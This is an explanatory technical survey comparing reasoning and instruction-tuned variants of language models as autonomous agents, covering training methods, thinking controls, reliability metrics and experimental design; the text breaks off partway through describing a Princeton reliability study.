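# Reasoning and instruction-tuned variants of the same language model: how reliable each is as an autonomous decision-maker

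## What are the two variants, and what does reliability mean for an agent?

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train these models further to follow instructions, and many of the resulting models come in two variants. An *instruct variant* responds directly to input from a user or another program. A *reasoning variant* first writes a *thinking trace*, working text where it tries approaches and checks intermediate results, before giving its visible answer. Some developers release the two as separate models, while others release a *hybrid model*, a single set of weights that can run with thinking on or off.

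Either variant can run as an *agent*, which repeatedly chooses an action, such as a database query or a file edit, and uses the result to decide what to do next. A surrounding program, the *scaffold*, supplies the tools and carries out the actions. Nobody approves each step, so a mistake takes effect before anyone sees it. Reliability therefore matters as well as ability when choosing between the variants. An agent that handles a refund request correctly on Monday but gets the same request wrong on Tuesday is a problem for its operator, even if its average performance is good.

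### How developers make each variant

Both variants start from a base model, which the developer has trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token. A base model continues documents well but often doesn't follow instructions. For example, it may well respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer.

The first step in making an instruct variant is supervised fine-tuning. People or stronger models write a large set of instructions with good responses, and the base model trains on these pairs with the same next-token objective used in pretraining. It learns what a response looks like, including where to stop and how to write tool requests in a format the scaffold can read.

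Preference training follows. For one prompt the developer samples two responses, A and B, and a person or another model picks the better one. A common method then fits a reward model, a separate network that gives each response a score r, so that the predicted chance of A winning is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of responses. Both methods train the model on opinions about finished responses.

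Developers train a reasoning variant with a different signal. They collect tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or coding problems with tests. The model writes a long trace and a final answer, and the checker returns 1 or 0. In a typical set-up, the developer samples a group of attempts at each problem. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in attempts that beat the group's average and lowers it for the rest. Developers don't have to write the traces by hand, and in the simplest version of this method they don't grade them either. Habits such as testing a result or starting again become more common because they lead to more correct answers.

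A reward on the final answer does not penalise a bad argument that happens to reach the right conclusion. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count a trace as a failure of reasoning if it is unsound, or unfaithful to the process that produced the conclusion, even when the conclusion is right. This matters to an operator who supervises an agent by reading its traces.

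Distillation is the cheaper method. A strong reasoning model writes out its reasoning on many problems. The developer keeps the traces that end in correct answers and trains a smaller model on them with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The smaller model learns to copy the form of the reasoning without going through the trial and error that produced it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released several small models of this kind alongside its R1 reasoning model in January 2025.

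Real training pipelines mix these methods. Papernotes' *Qwen2.5 / Qwen3*, a set of notes on Alibaba's Qwen models, lists four post-training stages for the hybrid Qwen3, in order: a "cold start" on long worked reasoning, reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, a fusion stage that teaches one model to answer with or without thinking, and general reinforcement learning. So Qwen3 has had reasoning training even when it runs with thinking off, and some of that training may carry over into its direct answers.

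### Separate checkpoints, a switch, or a dial

The first Qwen3 models, which Alibaba released in April 2025, could each switch between thinking and non-thinking modes, according to the Qwen documentation. A few months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-Thinking-2507 with a separate instruct counterpart. The two are separate checkpoints from the same family, each with its own weights. This suits researchers because each model can run in the mode it was built for, but the two differ in more than whether they think before answering.

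A hybrid model can turn reasoning on or off without changing its weights. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* guide to its V4 models describes an on/off parameter for thinking, which is on by default.

Many vendors now also offer graded *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much a model thinks. DeepSeek has this setting in addition to its switch. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released in December 2026, has four effort levels and an off position, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). According to Microsoft's developer reference page *ReasoningEffort type*, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 introduced the value "none" and used it by default, while earlier models could not skip reasoning.

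Some of the strongest models no longer let developers turn reasoning off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as models that do not support the "none" setting, though smaller related models do. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide to its Claude models, shows the same change within one product line. Claude Opus 4.8 does not think unless the developer asks for it. Claude Opus 5 thinks by default, but the developer can turn this off at the lower effort levels. Claude Opus 5.5 rejects any request to turn thinking off.

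Google separates the two variants less sharply. *Gemini thinking* lists "low" as the lowest thinking level for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, and "minimal" for several of their predecessors. "Minimal" nearly turns thinking off for most requests, but *Gemini が考えています*, the Japanese edition of the guide, warns that it does not guarantee thinking is off.

| Developer | Models | Can a developer turn thinking off? |
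|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | No |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Only the thinking ahead of the response, at high effort or below |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, at high effort or below |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash | No; the lowest level is "low" |
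| DeepSeek | V4-Flash, V4-Pro | Yes |
| TechNode on Alibaba | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Yes |

The models marked "No" have no instruct variant to test, so direct comparisons have to come from smaller or older models, or from families with open weights. It is uncertain how far the results apply to the strongest systems.

An effort setting is also an imprecise control on how much a model thinks. On recent Claude models thinking is adaptive, so even with thinking on, the model may skip it on a simple request and return no trace. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that effort also affects how many files the model reads, how much it verifies, and how much of a task it does before checking in with the user. If an agent does better at high effort, the extra checking may have helped as much as the extra thinking. The labels can also be misleading, since V4-Pro ran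 requests for low effort at high effort, at least until a change that DeepSeek planned for August 2026.

### One step of an agent

DeepSeek's guide illustrates the loop with a small working agent. A user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The agent has one tool that returns today's date and another that returns the weather for a given city and date.

Both variants start the step the same way, with the *context*, which is everything the model receives. It consists of the user's question and a description of each tool, including the arguments the tool needs.

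The thinking trace comes next, and only the reasoning variant writes one. In DeepSeek's sample, the model writes in its trace that it needs a date for the weather tool and should look up the date first.

The model then writes a *tool call*, a structured output that names a function and its arguments. Here it names the date function, with no arguments. A tool call is text in a strict notation. For example, one DeepSeek prompt format, posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, puts the function's name in one tag and each argument in another, with a flag that marks the argument as a plain string or as structured data. Both variants need *format compliance*, which means their output must match an exact form that can be checked.

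The scaffold reads the call, finds the function in a table, runs it, and appends the result to the context. In the sample, the result is 2026-04-19, and the loop starts again. In its new trace, the model works out that tomorrow is 20 April, then calls the weather tool with "Hangzhou" and "2026-04-20". The tool returns cloudy weather, 7 to 13 degrees. On the third pass, the model writes an answer with no tool call, so the scaffold stops.

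An instruct variant could do all of this, but unless it worked out the date in its visible text, it would have to get from 19 to 20 April while writing the call's argument. That is trivial for a one-day difference, but much harder when a refund depends on a fare class, a cancellation date and an exception in the company's policy. The model may then make the call before it has written any text connecting those facts.

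Under this stopping rule, a small formatting error can make a task fail. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5, with thinking disabled, occasionally writes a tool call as plain text. A scaffold like DeepSeek's would find no call, treat the text as the final answer, and end the run with nothing done. Claude Haiku 5.5, also with thinking disabled, can skip a tool call it needs when the developer also asks for output in JSON, a standard notation for structured data. Anthropic gives no rates for these faults, so its warnings establish that they exist but not how much they matter.

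The variants also differ in what stays in their context from step to step. When tools are in use, DeepSeek requires the scaffold to send all earlier traces back with each new request, and returns an error if they are missing. Anthropic requires the traces from the current tool-use turn, complete and unmodified. A reasoning variant therefore has its earlier reasoning in context as well as its earlier actions. This helps it keep to a plan, but a wrong assumption from step two may still be in the context at step twenty, and long sessions fill up with old reasoning.

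Most recent Claude models can think between tool calls and so reason about each result before acting on it, but Claude Haiku 4.5 cannot. A scaffold can also turn thinking off by accident. On models that let a developer force a tool call, the forced response starts with the call and contains no thinking, so the reasoning variant behaves like an instruct one for that step. If the scaffold changes the thinking setting between a call and its result, Anthropic's service runs that request without thinking and raises no error. A developer therefore has to check the responses for thinking traces to know which variant acted.

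Because each step feeds the next, errors add up. If each step independently has a 99% chance of going right and no later step repairs a mistake, a 50-step task succeeds with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%. Real agents fix some of their errors, so this figure is too low, but it shows why a small difference in reliability per step could matter. Pan and colleagues also describe failures in the agent's loop rather than in any single output. An agent may pick the wrong tool, rely on stale memory, skip a check or retry without limit, while everything it writes looks plausible.

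### What it means for an agent to be reliable

Engineers mean more by a "reliable" agent than the everyday sense of one that usually succeeds. For Pan and colleagues, a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, the conditions under which the claim holds (the "operational envelope"), and evidence. The definition of failure has to cover unacceptable conduct as well as wrong results, so an agent that completes a booking by reading another customer's records has failed. They also consider a system reliable when it detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a person, though most benchmarks would score that as a failure.

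They add that evidence holds only for the configuration that produced it, so when a prompt, tool or model changes, the affected parts need new tests. Switching thinking on or off surely counts as such a change, so one variant's reliability record doesn't transfer to the other.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), draws on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to divide reliability into four dimensions for measurement.

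*Consistency* means behaving the same way across runs under identical conditions, where a *run* is one complete attempt at a task from the same starting point. It applies to a run's outcome, its sequence of actions, and the time and money it uses. An agent may be consistent in one of these respects and not in another. For example, it might always solve a task but take different actions each time, which would probably matter more to an auditor than to a customer.

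*Robustness* is stable performance when conditions change in ways that should not matter. Rabanser and colleagues consider tool failures, changes in data format, and reworded instructions. The score is the success rate under the changed conditions divided by the success rate under normal ones, capped at 1. An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 60% when someone rephrases the request scores 0.75.

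*Predictability* is how well a user can predict an agent's failures from its stated confidence. It has two parts, calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is the match between confidence and success rate, so an agent should complete about 80% of the tasks on which it states 80% confidence. *Discrimination* means that the agent's confidence is higher on tasks it completes than on tasks it fails. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and states 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell from its confidence which tasks to check. The Brier score captures both parts. In the form used here, it is 1 minus the average of (c − y)^2, where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

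*Bounded harm* concerns how bad the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues call it safety, in a deliberately narrow sense, and compute it as

1 − (chance of a violation) × (average severity of a violation)

Severity is 0.25 for a minor breach, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits medium breaches on 10% of its tasks scores 0.95, as does one that commits serious breaches on 5%, though few operators would regard the two as equal. Because the score is an average, it hides rare disasters. For a similar reason, the researchers keep this dimension out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate hard constraint.

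All four dimensions are distinct from ability, because a strong agent can be erratic and a weak one can be dependable within the narrow range of tasks it can do. Thinking could in principle improve one dimension and worsen another, so it makes sense to test the variants on each separately.

### Measuring consistency over repeated runs

Let p be an agent's success rate on one task, the share of a very large number of runs that would succeed. Two measures describe what happens over k independent runs of that task:

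pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = average over tasks of p^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits work where someone can pick out the good attempt, as when a programmer runs tests on several candidate solutions. Pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed. It fits an autonomous agent better, because every attempt the agent makes takes effect. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level.

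*Outcome consistency* asks how far repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail:

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)^2

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. This contribution, (2p − 1)^2, equals 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25, where p is the probability of success, p(1 − p) is the variance of the success-or-failure outcome, and 0.25 is the maximum variance.

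An agent that always solves eight of ten tasks and always fails the other two has the same average success rate as an agent that solves each task 80% of the time. A benchmark that reports only this average does not distinguish between them.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@4 | 0.80 | 0.998 |
| pass^4 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| pass^8 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Outcome consistency C | 1 | 0.36 |

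Agent A gets the same result each time it repeats a task. Agent B has a probability of 0.8^4, or 0.41, of succeeding four times in a row on a task, and each task contributes (1.6 − 1)^2 = 0.36 to its consistency. These two agents are the extreme cases. Any agent with an average success of 0.80 has a pass^4 between 0.41 and 0.80 and a consistency between 0.36 and 1, depending on how its failures are spread over the tasks.

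Agent B is clearly preferable when there is a dependable checker and time for several attempts, because it almost always succeeds eventually. Agent A is easier to manage when left unsupervised. Its operator can identify once which two tasks it always fails and give them to a person, while agent B may fail on any task. Agent A is also more predictable. If both agents knew their own odds of success exactly, agent A could achieve a perfect Brier score of 1, while agent B could do no better than 0.84.

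An agent that fails every task every time has a perfect consistency of C = 1, so C means little without the success rate. Researchers also have to estimate p from a handful of runs, which makes the estimate of C too high by 4p(1 − p)/K on average, where K is the number of runs per task. With five runs, agent B would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, and an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.20 instead of 0. Because this bias shrinks with more runs, a consistency score from five runs of one variant is not comparable with a score from twenty runs of the other.

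## When is a comparison of the two variants fair?

Unequal numbers of runs are one of many things that can make two variants look more different than they are. Suppose a reasoning variant completes 70% of a benchmark's tasks and an instruct variant completes 60%. The gap may come from thinking, newer training data, a larger token limit, or a scaffold that suits one model better. An operator choosing between the two products can test them as the developer ships them, but a researcher studying the effect of thinking itself has to hold everything else fixed.

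### Four designs, from strongest to weakest

The strongest design switches thinking on and off in a hybrid model. The weights are identical, so apart from chance, any gap comes from the switch or from something that changes with it, such as the length of the output. Liu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, tested DeepSeek's hybrid model this way on Terminal Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. In the same scaffold, it scored 46.4% with thinking and 37.1% without. The effect can vary a lot within one benchmark. In *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of smart-home agents, the same model completed 74% of simple personalised-memory tasks with thinking and 48% without, but on ambiguous requests of medium difficulty it scored 78% with thinking and 80% without. *AgentWebBench* (2026) likewise found a large benefit in web search and little in deep research.

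The next best option is to compare separate checkpoints of the same family and size. But the developer has usually given the two models different post-training data, so a reasoning variant that writes better tool calls may have been trained on more examples of them. This comparison can show which released model is better, but it can't establish the reason for the difference.

A comparison between a model and its distilled version is weaker still. The two share their pretraining, but distillation may add some skills and weaken others. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, ran several reasoning models on multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool use. R1-Distill-14B completed 0.9% of the tasks and Qwen3-14B completed 34.4%. These models come from different families, so the result is only weak evidence,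 but it suggests that a distilled model can do badly as an agent for reasons unrelated to thinking. If the distilled model was trained from a raw base model, comparing the two also mixes the effect of reasoning with that of learning to follow instructions.

The weakest design compares whole groups of reasoning and non-reasoning models. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which tests tool-using agents under noisy conditions, sorts 24 models into two such groups. In the first setting it lists, the thinking group includes Qwen3-max at 0.87 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 at 0.53, while DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking off scores 0.55. Either group can score higher, depending on which models a reader picks. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) splits its leaderboard the same way "to ensure fair comparison". The split helps readers compare models within one list, but a difference between the lists could come from the models' developers,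 sizes or ages.

| Design | What it holds fixed | What can still differ | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking on and off, same weights | Size and all training | Output length, sampling settings, reasoning in the visible answer | The effect of the switch in that model |
| Separate checkpoints, one family and size | Size and usually pretraining | Post-training data and rewards | Which released variant does better |
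| A model and its distilled version | Size and pretraining | Skills gained or lost in distillation | The effect of distillation as a whole |
| Groups of models | Tasks and scoring | Developer, size, age and training | A correlation across models |

### Models that reason with thinking switched off

Even comparing one hybrid model with thinking on and off has a serious weakness, because the model often still reasons in its visible answer when thinking is off. Researchers call this *leakage*.

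In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen3-8B with a baseline, the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used two sets of competition mathematics problems (MATH500 and the harder AIME24) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA). For each set, they recorded the average output length and the total number of reflection words, such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively".

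| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 703 tokens, 0 words | 958 tokens, 646 words | 4,384 tokens, 83,703 words |
| AIME24 | 1,729 tokens, 0 words | 4,062 tokens, 184 words | 11,395 tokens, 12,184 words |
| GPQA | 775 tokens, 0 words | 1,365 tokens, 616 words | 7,451 tokens, 66,152 words |

Switching thinking off removes about 99% of the reflection words, but a judge model still found reasoning in 92–100% of the thinking-off outputs from Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B. The prompts may have caused some of this reasoning, since the prompt in the example the researchers print asks the model to reason step by step.

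Qwen2.5 also belongs to an earlier generation, so its shorter answers may have other causes. To address this, Wang and colleagues trained three versions of one Qwen2.5-7B model on 80,000 examples each. One was trained on thinking responses, one on direct responses, and a hybrid on a mixture of the two. On MATH500, the thinking-only model scored 86.7% and the direct-only model 53.1%, a gap of about 34 points. The hybrid scored 86.1% with thinking on and 77.4% with it off, a gap of about 9 points. With thinking off, the hybrid's answers still averaged 2,971 tokens, against 430 for the direct-only model, and contained 64,622 reflection words. A researcher who tested only the hybrid would therefore have greatly underestimated how much reasoning helps on these problems, although the 9-point gap is still the relevant figure for an operator choosing a setting for that hybrid.

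Leakage depends on the training recipe as well as the task, so "thinking off" is a different condition in different hybrid models. The same hybrid leaked very little on AIME24, where its thinking-off answers averaged 854 tokens and contained one reflection word in total. In another experiment, with 20,000 training examples, Wang and colleagues trained a model first on thinking data alone and then on the mixture. Its thinking-off answers on MATH500 averaged 870 tokens, compared with 2,214 when they mixed the data from the start.

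Length and reflection words are rough signs of reasoning, since a long answer can be padding and a short one can contain the crucial step. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, propose three more exact measures of the visible text around an answer:

- The *Empty-Thinking Rate* is the share of outputs that contain an answer and nothing else of substance.
- *Question–Pre-answer Relevance* measures how closely the text before the answer relates to the question. It is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two, and 0 if there is no such text.
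- The *Explicit Inference Rate* is the share of outputs in which a judge model finds an actual step of reasoning, such as a calculation or an elimination.

For the question "42 + 79 = ?", an output that opens with "Let me think about this" isn't empty, but it has little relevance. Restating the question would raise the relevance score without adding any inference. "40 + 70 is 110, and 2 + 9 is 11" counts as inference, though it is short. On average, five human annotators agreed with the judge 98.8% of the time on whether a text contained inference.

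Lei and colleagues ran six models, including three sizes of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with thinking off or, for Gemini-3-Flash, at its "minimal" setting. The Explicit Inference Rate was 5.15% on yes/no questions, 45.57% on multiple-choice questions and 99.69% on open-ended ones. When they also told the models to answer without any reasoning, the rates fell to 0.12%, 5.39% and 62.00%. On open-ended questions, this instruction lowered accuracy by about 15 points among the models that can fully disable thinking.

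The form of the question alone can change a model's inference rate. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B had an inference rate of 87% on one set of multiple-choice mathematics questions. When the same questions were rewritten, the rate was 37% if the model only had to say whether a proposed answer was correct, and 90% if it had to produce the answer itself.

These are single questions rather than agent tasks. However, a tool call resembles an open-ended question because the model has to produce the arguments itself. An agent with thinking turned off may therefore reason in visible text before many of its calls, unless the scaffold makes its response start with the call. Lei and colleagues tested a similar restriction on four models by starting each response so that the answer had to come first. Accuracy fell from 84% to 75% on yes/no questions and from 84% to 33% on open-ended ones. A fair report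 on agents should therefore state how much visible text the instruct variant writes before it acts and whether the scaffold allowed any.

### What separate checkpoints can show

Separate checkpoints reduce leakage, but they also differ in training data. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used pairs of such checkpoints in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* to study which behaviours reasoning training makes more common. They collected 15,282 responses from 15 open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on six benchmarks of text and image questions. GPT-4o judged whether each response contained each of nine behaviours.

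Three behaviours were much more common in the reasoning variants. Depending on the benchmark, these variants corrected themselves in 21–55% of responses, against 3–15% for the comparison models. They tested hypotheses, by considering alternatives or separate cases, in 22–52% against 4–18%, and expressed uncertainty in 25–85% against 4–28%. Longer responses offer more chances for any behaviour to appear, but for text models the differences remained among responses of similar length, except in the shortest fifth.

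To see whether these habits go with correct answers, Nyandwi and colleagues calculated the *lift* of each behaviour b:

Lift(b) = P(correct, given that b is present) − P(correct, given that b is absent)

For text models, the lift was +12.4 points for self-correction, +1.0 for hypothesis testing and −13.9 for expressions of uncertainty. Confidence that matched the strength of the argument had a lift of +79.6 points, but reasoning variants showed it no more often than instruct variants (66.1% against 67.9% on MATH-500). Frequent self-correction and expressions of uncertainty in a trace therefore do not by themselves show that an agent is reliable.

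That last lift figure may be inflated because the judge saw the correct answer. It may have been readier to call a response's confidence justified when it knew the response was right. The researchers reply that the judge rarely gave this label to lucky guesses, where the answer was right but the reasoning was poor. This shows that the label doesn't merely track correctness, but it doesn't rule out some inflation. Lift also doesn't show causation, since a model may express doubt because a question is hard.

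Self-correction seems more useful after a response has gone wrong. When a response to a MATH-500 problem contained at least one reasoning failure, the reasoning variants still reached the right answer 40.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the instruct variants. On LogiQA2, a test of logical arguments, the reasoning variants recovered less often than the instruct variants (11.1% compared with 24.5%). Recovering from errors would be valuable for an agent, though these tests involved no tools or actions.

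Some of the pairs are not closely matched, such as the Qwen3 thinking models and the Qwen2.5 instruct models, which are a generation older. The study's cleanest comparison uses two early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B that share a base model and ran with the same settings. Self-correction appeared in 34.5% of the thinking checkpoint's responses and 1.0% of the instruct checkpoint's. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 33.1% and 1.0%, respectively. Both checkpoints had been through only supervised fine-tuning, so these differences arose before reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning data still differed and probably explains much of the gap, since models learn to reproduce words like "wait" that are common in their training responses.

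### Sampling settings, token limits and hidden reasoning

Developers often recommend different sampling settings for the two variants. The most important is *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Nyandwi and colleagues ran the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B at temperature 1.0 and the instruct version at 0.7, with a penalty on repeated content for the instruct version only. Different temperatures matter most in studies of consistency, such as the Princeton study of agent reliability, because a higher temperature makes runs vary more even if thinking has no effect. But a single temperature for both variants may suit one of them badly. Ideally, a study would report results both with the recommended settings for each variant and with the same temperature for both.

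Equal token limits can also be unfair. Qwen3-8B's answers on AIME24 averaged 11,395 tokens with thinking on and 4,062 with it off, so a shared limit of 8,192 tokens would cut off many of the thinking answers and far fewer of the direct ones. Agents have the same problem over a whole run. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2, with thinking on, often checked its own work repeatedly until it exceeded its 128,000-token context limit. On search benchmarks, more than 20% of cases exceeded the limit. On one of these benchmarks, BrowseComp, managing the context raised the score from 51.4% to 67.6%. A run that exceeds the limit is a real failure if an operator will face the same limit, but a study should still count such runs separately from wrong decisions, because a larger budget might fix them.

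Researchers can't check the thinking of many commercial models. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI and Google encrypt their models' reasoning traces, Anthropic shows a summary and encrypts the rest, and DeepSeek returns plain text. Lei and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mostly answered yes/no and multiple-choice questions without explanation, even when asked to think step by step. Their measures cover only visible text, so they can't establish how the model reached those answers.

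### Whether the model gets its earlier thinking back

A scaffold can also handicap the reasoning variant by dropping its earlier reasoning traces. The model then has its past tool calls and their results, but not the options it had ruled out.

The Chinese developer MiniMax (2025) compared runs of its M2 model that kept earlier thinking with runs that discarded it. Keeping it raised the score from 64 to 87 on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, from 31.4 to 44.0 on BrowseComp, and from 67.9 to 75.7 on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, the gain was only 2.2 points. By comparison, the two modes of DeepSeek-V3.2, a different model tested in a different set-up, differ by about 3 points on τ²-bench. MiniMax gave no margins of error, and it had a commercial reason to publish these figures because it was urging developers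 to use its own interface. Its later technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), also says that keeping earlier thinking helps, but adds no numbers.

Users can lose the reasoning traces by accident. MiniMax explained that a widely used OpenAI interface had no way to send them back to the model, and that many applications left them out even when their interface allowed it.

Li and colleagues tested eight open models on multi-turn BFCL tasks, with three runs per condition. In one condition they kept all the model's earlier traces in its context, and in another they deleted those from before the latest user message.

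| Model | Success with traces kept | Success with earlier traces deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% |

Deleting the reasoning traces severely hurt two models, made little difference to five, and slightly helped one that almost always failed anyway. Size doesn't explain the pattern, as the three 32B models range from no loss in success rate to losing nearly all of it. A model can also do more work without its traces even when its success rate doesn't change. On one task, Qwen3-8B succeeded both times but needed 6 tool calls with its traces and 410 without them.

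Other results conflict with these. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping the traces improved Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B by about 3–5% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, while the largest benefit within Li and colleagues' margin of error for Qwen3-8B is 2.2 points. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), deleting all past thinking cut an agent's input by 63.6% and raised its average score on 80 work tasks from 0.627 to 0.718. Li and colleagues' results probably differ from MiniMax's partly because they never deleted traces from the current round of tool calls. MiniMax's technical report describes removing earlier thinking before every call to the model, which could erase a plan halfway through a task.

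Developers' own rules for keeping reasoning traces differ too, even between versions of one model. DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps its traces while tool results come in but discards them when a new user message arrives. Some scaffolds, including Terminus and Roo Code, deliver tool results as user messages, so V3.2 loses its traces at every step. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend non-thinking models for those scaffolds, and they tested V3.2's thinking mode on Terminal Bench with Claude Code instead. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4 keeps its whole reasoning history across user messages when it is using tools. The same scaffold could therefore be unfair to V3.2's reasoning variant but fair to V4's.

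## Does the same task get the same result each time?

Thinking could make an agent's results either more or less consistent. A model samples its thinking trace one token at a time, so a trace of a thousand tokens gives two runs many places to diverge. One run may start with a customer's booking and another with the refund policy, and that choice affects the rest of the trace. But a trace also gives the model a chance to correct mistakes before it acts. If both runs do so, they can reach the same result by different routes.

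A small calculation shows how these effects trade off. Suppose an agent makes a decisive mistake in 30% of its runs of a task without thinking. It succeeds in the other 70%, so the task contributes (2 × 0.7 − 1)^2 = 0.16 to outcome consistency. Now suppose thinking adds chances to go wrong, so that 50% of runs contain a decisive mistake, but the model catches some of them before acting.

| Share of mistakes caught | Success rate | Contribution to consistency |
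|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| 40% | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.81 |

In this example, the model has to catch 40% of its mistakes to break even, so whether thinking helps depends on how often it recovers after its reasoning goes wrong.

### How often a trace recovers

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, measured how well nine open-weight reasoning models recover when their reasoning traces are altered. They used only problems that all nine models had already solved: 600 in mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic. They cut each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and made one of seven changes there. Two of the changes kept the content correct, for example by adding a sound step from another model. Two inserted noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other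 three added a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact, or the opening of a trace about an unrelated topic. Each model then continued from each of its altered traces eight times, producing about 2.9 million continuations in total.

The main test required a correct answer in at least five of the eight continuations, and in most cases the models passed it on nearly every problem. Larger models recovered more often, and disturbances near the start of a trace did more damage than later ones.

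This is good evidence that reasoning models can correct themselves, but the test is lenient as a measure of consistency. A problem passes with five correct continuations out of eight, but it would contribute only 0.06 to outcome consistency. The test also favored the models by using problems that each model had already shown it could solve. An agent working at the limit of its ability may not recover so well, and further reasoning can't undo an action it has already taken, such as sending a refund.

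Recovery also takes extra text. Noise and misleading changes lengthened some traces by more than 200%. An agent that recovers this way may get the same result each time but vary widely in cost and response time.

One harmless change did lower accuracy: when another model paraphrased the trace so far without changing its content, the reasoning model wrote less and got more answers wrong. The paraphrases had removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check", whereas other disturbances prompted the model to write them. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is central to recovering from disturbances, but paraphrasing also changed the style of the whole trace, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of doubt. Nyandwi and colleagues found that expressions of uncertainty tend to accompany wrong answers. Both findings can be true, because a model may express doubt mostly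 when it is struggling and still benefit from doing so.

All nine models were reasoning models, so this experiment can't show whether instruct variants recover less often. A smaller test in the same work compares the two using BIG-Bench Mistake, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a written solution. The models tested included the separate thinking and instruct checkpoints of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

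| Type of problem | Thinking | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Matching brackets | 38.1% | 15.2% |
| Logical deduction | 76.8% | 57.2% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 76.4% | 76.0% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 83.8% | 82.9% |
| Sorting words | 50.8% | 2.8% |

The thinking checkpoint found many more errors in three types of problem and about the same number in the other two. Finding more errors should help an agent recover from them, but only repeated runs can show whether its results become more consistent.

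### Fifteen agents in the Princeton study

The broadest set of repeated runs comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA (which involve web browsing, files and code) and airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The main results use only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys. The researchers planned to run each task five times.

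Their consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources. For actions, they compare pairs of runs on the mix of action types and on the order of the actions. If one run searches, reads and then books, while another reads, searches and then books, the mix is identical and scores 1. Turning one order into the other takes two edits to a sequence of three actions, so the order scores 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. For resources such as money and time, the score is e^(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation across runs divided by the mean. An agent whose spending typically varies by 30% around its average scores 0.74.

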